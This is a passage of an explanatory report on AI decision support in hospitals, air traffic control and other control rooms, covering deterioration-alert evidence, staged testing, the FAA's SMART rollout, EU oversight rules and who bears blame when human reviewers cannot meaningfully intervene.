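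The later study of the hospital found no significant change between 2016 and 2021 in overall mortality or in the rate of cardiac arrests, strokes, respiratory arrests and sepsis that began after admission. Grosman-Rimon and colleagues suggest that the centre may have prevented the rise that occurred at other hospitals during the pandemic. They can't test this because the study had no comparison hospital.

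### Nurses who screen alerts from a distance

Kaiser Permanente, a health system that owns 21 hospitals in Northern California, uses a program called the Advance Alert Monitor to find deteriorating patients. Every hour, a statistical model estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. The model uses laboratory results, vital signs, other illnesses and how long the patient has been in hospital. If the risk reaches 8%, the software sends an alert.

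In the first two hospitals, clinicians could see the scores on a dashboard. In the other 19, Kaiser hid the scores from ward staff to avoid alert fatigue, in which people who get too many alerts stop responding to them. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure in those 19 hospitals. A specially trained nurse working remotely reads the patient's chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse in the hospital, who examines the patient and calls the physician. The physician can start treatment, move the patient to intensive care or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation. The remote nurse then monitors whether the hospital follows the protocol.

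Under the cost rule for alerts, a threshold as low as 8% is workable because reading a chart takes little time and the warning doesn't require an instant response. The model produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. A bedside nurse with five patients would therefore see about one alert a week, too few to learn which alerts to believe. A remote nurse covering 700 patients would see about 20 a day.

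Kaiser introduced the program at different hospitals at different times between August 2016 and February 2019, so researchers could compare patients who triggered an alert with patients who would have triggered one at hospitals where the program was not yet running. They analysed 15,487 hospital stays with the program and 28,462 without it. After adjustment for age, illness and trends over time, patients in the program were 16% less likely to die within 30 days (95% interval 10% to 22%). Grosman-Rimon and colleagues put the benefit at 3.0 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients. Before adjustment, fewer patients in the program went to intensive care (17.7% against 20.9%), and survivors went home sooner (6.5 days against 7.2).

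This is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because hospitals with and without the program were treating patients at the same time. But only the first three hospitals started in a random order, and Kaiser scheduled the others for practical reasons. The comparison group also included patients from the year before the rollout, so the result depends partly on how well the researchers, most of whom worked for Kaiser, adjusted for other improvements in care.

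The study also doesn't show how much the model contributed. Hospitals in the program had a fixed protocol, staff training, and rapid-response nurses who were on duty at all hours and had no regular patients. Kaiser Permanente (2020) attributes the better outcomes partly to these arrangements. A hospital that bought only the model would get alerts for only about half of the patients who deteriorate, since the model's sensitivity at the alert threshold is 49%.

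### What the randomised trials found

*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 randomised trials of systems that monitor patients for deterioration, and compares three types with usual care. Rule-based alerts apply fixed criteria or add up points, predictive models estimate each patient's risk from past data, and continuous monitoring uses sensors that stay on the patient. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths or transfers with the system.

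| Type of system | Odds ratio for death (95% interval) | Odds ratio for unplanned transfer to intensive care (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based alerts | 0.91 (0.35 to 2.30) | 1.20 (0.56 to 2.59) |
| Predictive models | 1.22 (0.61 to 2.31) | 0.95 (0.58 to 1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36 to 1.29) | 0.70 (0.37 to 1.28) |

All the intervals include both a large benefit and serious harm, and Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in every comparison as very low. The estimates for death come from only six trials with 13,716 observations, less than a third of the number of hospital stays in the Kaiser study. A benefit as large as Kaiser's would fall well within the interval for predictive models, so the trials neither confirm nor contradict it.

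The CoMET trial shows how hard such systems are to test. Some beds had a display of the patient's predicted risk and others did not. Clinicians tended to move patients who seemed sicker into the beds with displays, evidently because they thought the displays were useful. This made the two groups of patients hard to compare.

The January 2026 review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* found a similar divide between types of study. Early warning scores appeared to reduce deaths in hospital, but the improvement came from before-and-after studies with no comparison group. The better-controlled studies showed no improvement.

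Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can change treatment without visibly affecting survival. In one study in the 2023 review by Grosman-Rimon and colleagues, 70.8% of patients whose alerts reached staff received at least one sepsis treatment, compared with 55.8% of the control group. Deaths and transfers to intensive care were similar in both groups. Yin and colleagues combined two trials of alerts in emergency departments and found that the average time to antibiotics was 11% shorter, but the interval ranged from about 50% shorter to 50% longer. When they added SCREEN, a trial of rule-based sepsis alerts with a longer follow-up, the odds ratio for death with rule-based systems became 0.86, with a narrower interval of 0.53 to 1.41.

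The CONCERN trial tested a different source of information, nurses' record-keeping. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* explains that nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change, but find it hard to justify calling a doctor on that basis. A worried nurse may check on a patient more often or write extra comments. CONCERN turns such patterns into a risk score, which the nurse can cite in addition to a feeling. Unlike advice from a command centre, which has to be passed to the ward, this score starts with the nurse at the bedside and helps that nurse persuade others.

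The trial covered ordinary wards and intensive care. Yin and colleagues report that patients had a lower risk of death at any given time with CONCERN, but more unexpected transfers to intensive care. Extra transfers can be a good sign if staff are recognising deterioration sooner. The corrected results show that hospital stays were about 4% shorter (95% interval 1% to 7%), or roughly five hours in a five-day stay. This is one of the more encouraging results for a deterioration score, but it comes from a single trial. The score might also work less well if nurses came to rely on it and checked patients less on their own initiative, because it is based on those checks.

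### Sending alerts to a central team or to the bedside

Stanford Hospital sends deterioration alerts directly to the patient's nurse and physician. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes a model that recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes from 31 measures. The alert prompts them to meet and go through a checklist together. In a validation study at the chosen threshold, about 20% of alerts were followed by deterioration, and the model flagged about 20% of the patients who deteriorated.

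| | Kaiser Permanente | Humber River | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the alert first | Remote nurse | Senior nurse in the command centre | The patient's nurse and physician |
| What that person can check | The chart | The chart, and the patient after a walk | The chart and the patient |
| Next step | Contact the hospital's rapid-response nurse | Follow up with the ward | Meet and complete a checklist |

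Central screening reduces interruptions for ward staff. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are justified, and a remote nurse passes on 18 of those and 30 of the 80 false ones. The ward gets 48 calls instead of 100, and about 38% are justified instead of 20%. A call from a colleague who has read the chart is also harder to ignore than a message on a screen, and on-screen messages made little difference in the Copenhagen emergency-call trial. But the remote nurse has wrongly dismissed two deteriorating patients, and every justified call arrives a few minutes later than a direct alert, which matters a great deal if the patient has stopped breathing but little if the ward has 12 hours' warning.

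A remote nurse also works from the same record as the model. If someone has entered one patient's blood pressure under another patient's name, the chart will seem to confirm the alert, but a bedside nurse can see that the patient is sitting up and eating lunch.

Dutch hospitals have tried both arrangements for remotely monitored patients. According to *The organization of virtual care centers*, some let each hospital's own nurses handle the alerts, and one nurse estimated that about 20% went on to a specialist. In centralised centres, a front office first filters out problems that don't need a nurse, such as a patient who can't install the app. Nobody has shown which arrangement is better for patients. Yin and colleagues didn't compare ways of delivering alerts and found no trial that directly compared the three types of system.

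### Roles, authority and handovers

Many hospital command centres have no formal power over the wards. *Application of a Human Factors Systems Approach to Healthcare Control Centres* (Paterson, Chari and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 73 papers and found that some centres give orders while others only coordinate. For example, a surgical ward may be keeping a bed for a patient who will leave the operating theatre at 16:00 when the centre wants it for someone who has waited nine hours in the emergency department. The ward may refuse if the centre can only ask, and the accurate forecast that prompted the call is then of no use. A centre that can insist may solve the emergency department's problem by holding up the operating theatre.

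Paterson and colleagues describe such tensions as common, because each department has its own goals and tends to solve its own problems in ways that harm the hospital as a whole. They report that sharing a room helps staff understand one another's work and communicate faster. Support from senior managers also matters, especially when a ward and the centre disagree. The choice of who sits in the room matters as well. The published account of the Johns Hopkins centre includes bed managers and transfer staff but not housekeeping, so someone who needed a bed cleaned would still have had to phone housekeeping.

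The division of authority can also be unclear at command level. In a mass-casualty exercise at Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Sweden, two command groups worked in different rooms. The observers couldn't tell which group had the authority to decide what, and the groups spent time discussing matters that the hospital's plan had already settled. *Determining surgical surge capacity with a hybrid simulation exercise* also reports that the coordinating nurse struggled to keep track of how many beds were free. A command-centre display might have helped with the bed count, but the groups would still have needed another way to know which of them was in charge.

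Staff also need a reason to trust the display. Before Johns Hopkins built its centre, information about patient flow was scattered across seven systems that didn't fully work together. Paterson and colleagues note that people lose trust when they find mistakes in data entered by hand. If ward staff have twice been called about an "empty" bed that had a patient in it, they will probably take the third call less seriously.

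Other industries have had decades to work on such problems in their control rooms, but hospitals seem to have drawn little on that experience. None of the 73 papers cites a human-factors standard for designing or running the centre. ISO 11064, the international standard for control rooms, would help with desks, screens and lighting, but much less with how command-centre staff should persuade nurses on the wards.

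An alert can also get lost at a change of shift. Suppose the centre phones at 18:40, the ward nurse plans to check the patient after finishing the medicines, and the night shift takes over at 19:00. The centre believes the ward is dealing with the alert, but the night nurse doesn't know about it. *Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* proposes giving every alert a status that the next nurse can see: acknowledged, assessed, escalated, resolved, or deferred with a reason. The proposal comes from children's cancer care and is untested, but it would suit any ward. The hospital could then count the alerts left open and check how many came just before a handover.

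## Testing, approval and responsibility

Developers can find many faults before staff depend on a system, and at less risk to patients or passengers, by testing it in stages that get closer to real work. Once staff depend on the system, a hospital can find weaknesses in it by counting the alerts still open at a change of shift.

### Five stages of testing

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What stays unknown |
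|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | The system gives advice on past cases | Accuracy, false alarms, conditions in which the system fails | What would have happened if staff had acted differently |
| Simulator with operators | Operators handle staged faults, sometimes with wrong advice | Whether they catch errors, their workload, how long a takeover takes | Behaviour after months of use |
| Shadow mode | The system runs on live data, but its output doesn't affect operations | Late or missing data, the number of alerts per shift | How operators would respond |
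| Limited live use | A few operators use the system, with a fallback ready | Effects on real decisions | Rare failures, other sites and seasons |
| Monitoring | Staff track the system after its full introduction | Gradual changes in equipment, data and reliance | The size of the benefit, unless some cases go without advice |

Testing on recorded data can make a system look better than it is. If nurses enter vital signs 40 minutes late but the hospital's records keep only the time of measurement, the test will give the model each reading 40 minutes earlier than it would arrive on the ward. Shadow mode exposes the delay because the model runs on live data and has to wait for each entry.

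Past records also contain only the decisions people made. If a dispatcher held train A and the software would have held train B, the records can't show how much delay the software's choice would have caused. Engineers can estimate that delay in a simulator, but the result depends on the simulator's assumptions.

No stage with a small number of cases can rule out rare failures. If a system handles n cases without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as

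upper limit of the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n,

with 95% confidence. After 300 cases without a failure, the limit is 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the system would need about 30,000 such cases, all independent and similar to the ones it will meet later. Testers therefore need to stage rare failures in a simulator instead of waiting for them in live use.

Each stage works as a gate only if someone has decided beforehand which result would stop the project. After a large software update, the system should also return to an earlier stage, because operators may have learned to allow for weaknesses it no longer has and won't know about any new ones.

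### Testing AI agents like trainee controllers

Project Bluebird, the British air traffic partnership, took its pass mark from an existing exam for people. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* describes how researchers adapted NATS's five-month basic course for new trainees, which follows legal requirements for controller training. They assessed safety, controlling, planning and coordination, which here mainly meant delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed height. They left out radio communication and human factors, such as a trainee's attitude to mistakes.

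Developers could practise on about 30 exercises. For the exam, each agent directed simulated traffic in three 30-minute exercises that the project had held back. Instructors watched, graded each skill on a four-point scale and gave written reasons. A certified assessor then read all the reports and judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

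In January 2025, Falcon reached the standard only in coordination, and Hawk reached it in none of the four skills. Hawk retook the exam in August 2025 and reached the standard in every skill except safety.

Hawk, the rule-based agent with the display that controllers found easier to follow, improved after its developers acted on the assessor's comments. For example, they changed its rules so that it detected conflicts sooner and moved aircraft into position earlier.

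Both agents failed on safety, even though the assessor's comments record no case in which either let aircraft come too close. Trainee controllers learn to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. If one aircraft has to climb through another's height, the controller can ensure separation by first clearing it to a level 1,000 feet below the other. Clearing it all the way up because the two should pass six miles apart does not ensure separation, since that distance depends on the wind and on how promptly the pilot responds. The assessor noted six failures by Hawk to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, none of which would have shown up in a test that counted only aircraft coming too close.

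The researchers also checked whether instructors agreed with one another. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and they were about as consistent for agents as for people. This is far better than chance, but instructors still disagreed enough that one instructor's grade for one run means little.

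If Hawk's second exam used the same three exercises as its first, some of the improvement may be specific to those exercises. The exam also covers only the first part of a controller's training, and the agents worked alone. A controller who received Hawk's unsafe clearance as a recommendation might have rejected it or passed it on to the pilot. An agent that passed the exam would be ready for tests with controllers, which would need to establish whether they reject unsafe recommendations.

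### Why one session is not enough

Operators in a simulator test are usually using the system for the first time. Wang and Baiocchi compare people with different histories to explain what such a test leaves out. The table gives hypothetical results for four groups of operators handling similar cases.

| Previous experience with the advice | Advice today | Correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|
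| None | No | 80 |
| None | Yes | 88 |
| Three months | Yes | 84 |
| Three months | No | 74 |

The advice gives new users a gain of 8, which shrinks to 4 as they get used to it.

Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares the last row with the first. Here it is a loss of 6, because operators who have had advice for three months do worse without it than operators who never had it. Bainbridge predicted this loss, and it matters most in a takeover.

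A one-session experiment compares only the first two rows, so it would show twice the lasting benefit and miss the loss of skill. Such an experiment could instead understate the lasting benefit if operators learn with experience which advice to doubt, and nobody can tell in advance which error will occur.

To fill in all four rows, an employer would need the staggered starts and stops that Wang and Baiocchi propose, and control rooms may have too few people for that. GridOptions had eight users when TenneT tested it, which would leave two per row. Wang and Baiocchi's method also assumes that one person's decisions don't depend on whether colleagues have the advice, which is doubtful where operators share screens and hand over to each other. A railway could instead vary the advice between whole control rooms, but it would need many of them.

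A small employer can at least repeat the same kind of simulator exercise after one month, three months and a year, with the advice switched off for part of each session. If operators' performance declined, the employer couldn't be sure why without a comparison group, but it would know that they needed more practice.

### SMART in American airspace

The FAA is testing a new planning tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), in live use. It combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest routes and departure times. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that the company Air Space Intelligence won a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million for SMART and a replacement for the FAA's ageing traffic flow system.

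SMART advises traffic managers, who plan the use of the airspace as a whole. It does not advise the controllers who keep aircraft apart, as the company's chief executive emphasises in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* Specialists in an operations centre review each recommendation before passing it on, and local facilities can refuse it, according to Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*

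CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an FAA adviser promised a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above. Limited use of SMART began around Washington's three main airports on 21 September. The FAA then added centres in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami, and on 10 November it extended SMART to all 22 centres that manage high-altitude traffic.

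### The FAA's figures

The FAA says that SMART helped reroute 180 flights between September and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*). The time saved totals 30 hours over 50 days, from fewer than four flights a day. Scripps News reports that the agency also cites a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes.

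These figures are hard to interpret without the number of recommendations that staff refused, the number of flights that took longer, and the routes the FAA used for comparison. Traffic managers might have shortened some of the flights without SMART. A flight that arrives early may also delay another by taking its place in the queue to land. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) quotes a report that the agency had not shown how SMART might have helped passenger flights.

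The sample is also too small to show much about safety. Even if investigators had checked all 180 flights and found no problem, the true rate of problems could still be as high as 1.7% by the 3 ÷ n rule.

FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that officials present SMART, the agency's planning tool, as a way to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. But the FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, states that controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart and that SMART helps them do it. A planning tool can make that work easier or harder. If it sends ten extra flights through one sector to avoid a storm, the controller there has to keep ten more aircraft apart, even though the software has no connection to the radar screen.

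### Objections from the union and lawmakers

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said at the launch that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART". WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* reports that the union therefore could not judge the effect on controllers. The statement suggests that the FAA introduced SMART without the union's help in finding out how plans would affect the people who carry them out, but it is not evidence of a fault in the software.

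Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from northern Virginia, called for the FAA to suspend SMART on the day it started. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, eased some of his worries. A week later he and other Democrats asked for a pause. In their letter of 9 October (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation and that several sources had told them frontline staff learned of the launch only days before or not at all. On 13 October, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the FAA's risk assessments, performance standards and training.

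The nationwide expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. In another letter on 24 November, 24 House Democrats called the system "largely untested" and asked what data justified the decision. Davis reports that officials answered the general charge by saying that phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the expansion.

The November letter also mentions a nearly five-hour nationwide halt to flights on 13 November, three days after the expansion. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA attributes the halt to a telecommunications failure and has ruled out SMART as a contributor. Nothing published so far contradicts this, so the halt is not evidence against the tool.

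Bedford told lawmakers at a hearing on 1 December that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines. A congressman asked which benchmarks would show that it was ready to expand. Bedford replied that a safety officer was part of the project and that SMART was separate from controllers' systems, but he named no benchmarks, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. No independent evaluation appears to have come out by then.

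Bedford said that the FAA expanded SMART because airlines and others wanted to test it on routes outside the capital region. The expansion provides more varied data, but it ended the FAA's chance to compare delays at centres with and without SMART, much as Kaiser Permanente's researchers compared hospitals. The agency could still withhold a random share of recommendations and compare the flights. This test would need to run through a summer, because 50 autumn days include few of the thunderstorms that cause the worst delays.

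### Which rules apply in Europe

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Whether a control-room tool is high-risk depends on its intended use.

| Use | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Supply of electricity, gas, water or heating; road traffic | High-risk if the AI is a safety component |
| Emergency calls | High-risk if the AI classifies calls or sets priorities for dispatch |
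| Hospital deterioration alerts | High-risk if the software is a medical device that needs outside assessment |
| Chemical plants | Not listed as a use; high-risk if the AI is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, that need outside assessment |
| Railways and aviation | Mainly through each sector's own safety law |

A safety component protects equipment or people from harm. An AI system that warns of dangerous gas pressure would probably qualify. GridOptions is harder to classify because it helps prevent overloaded lines but does so during next-day planning. The EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for railways and aviation, but most of the Act's duties do not apply directly to systems in those sectors.

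Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

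These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date for listed uses, such as electricity supply and emergency calls, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Wilson and colleagues point out that the legal meaning of effective oversight is not yet clear. "Accept" and "reject" buttons might satisfy a narrow reading of Article 14 even if the operator has no time to choose between them.

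EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, sorts AI systems by how they share work with people:

- At level 1, AI assists a person. Level 1A supports the gathering and analysis of information, and level 1B supports the choice of an action.
- At level 2, people and AI work as a team. At level 2A the AI carries out tasks under a person's direction, and at level 2B the two work on a problem together and the AI has more freedom to act.
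- At level 3, the AI decides and acts. A person can override it at level 3A but not at level 3B.

SMART is outside EASA's jurisdiction, but a tool like it would be at level 1B. In its guidance, EASA asks for more evidence as the AI takes on more authority and as the possible harm grows. The level depends on the tool's design, so a level 1B tool whose users approve every recommendation may in practice work like a level 3 tool.

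### Medical devices and control-room standards

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but American law exempts some software that advises health professionals. To be exempt, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and professionals must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. FDA guidance treats urgency as a reason for regulation, because a nurse with two minutes to respond can't review that basis properly.

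The law also exempts software for hospital administration. A forecast that a hospital will be five beds short tomorrow would normally be exempt, while an alarm that a patient is about to stop breathing would normally count as a medical device. A command centre can display both on the same wall. The exemption for software that lets professionals review the reasons for its recommendations is based on the assumption that they will do so, which the experiments on explanations give some reason to doubt.

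Control room standards cover the setting in which people use the advice. ISO 11064, which hospital command centres seem to have largely overlooked, includes principles for both designing the layout of a control room and evaluating it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its review guidance NUREG-0711, expects designers to validate a new control room with crews in a realistic simulator. Neither document was written for software that learns from data, but testing with real crews would be just as useful for an AI tool as for new screens.

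### Blame without the power to intervene

The rules and the promises about SMART both depend on a person who makes the final decision. Critics object that this person may take the blame for an error they had no real chance to prevent. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Wilson and colleagues argue that the law can encourage such arrangements. Their example is a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies a reason to describe their systems as having a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did. Wilson and colleagues also cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two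 alone, with the losses occurring in decision tasks.

That result is a reason to test human oversight, but a weak argument for removing it. The benchmark is whichever performed better, the operator or the software, and an employer often can't know in advance which that will be, particularly for faults that are new to both. Operators may also have information that the software lacks.

The objection is strongest when the operator can't check the advice before the deadline, as may happen in live air traffic control. The operator's approval then shows little more than that someone was present. The objection is weaker for a grid planner who has an hour to compare strategies. Employers can tell which case applies to them by checking four things an operator needs to be able to intervene.

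| Requirement | What the operator needs | What is known about SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Longer before the deadline than checking takes, even on a busy shift | Favourable for plans made hours or days ahead; less clear for changes during the day |
| Information | The reasons, the uncertainty, and a source that doesn't depend on the tool | Public accounts say little about what reviewers see |
| Authority | The right to refuse without permission or punishment | Local facilities can refuse; lawmakers cite reports of retaliation against staff who raised safety concerns |
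| Staffing | Enough trained people to check the advice and to work without it | The operations centre is always staffed, but the FAA is thousands of controllers short |

CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* notes that the FAA declined to comment on the retaliation reports. The reports remain unproven, but they could still make a right of refusal less useful if employees believe them.

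Understaffing can cancel out the other three. Suppose a traffic manager receives 12 recommendations an hour, needs four minutes to check each, and has 30 minutes of other work. That makes 78 minutes of work in an hour. The manager has the authority to refuse every recommendation but has time to properly check only seven. The employer has to add staff, reduce the number of recommendations, or accept that nobody is properly checking the other five.

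Extra layers of review don't necessarily solve this. If two reviewers each independently catch half of all errors, a quarter get through. But the second reviewer may assume the first has already checked, and then nearly half get through. With SMART, a recommendation passes from the software to the operations centre and then to a local facility, so each reviewer needs to know what the previous one checked.

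AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reports that lawmakers have asked the FAA how it would assign responsibility if an AI recommendation contributed to a safety incident. A reasonable principle is that each party should be responsible for what it controls. The developer would be responsible for faults it could have found and limits it failed to disclose, the employer for training, staffing and deadlines, and the operator for ignoring a warning that was visible and left time to act.

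To apply this principle, investigators need a record of what was on the operator's screen, when the advice arrived, how long the operator had, and what other work was waiting. If the log contains only the recommendation and the name of the person who accepted it, that person is the easiest to blame.
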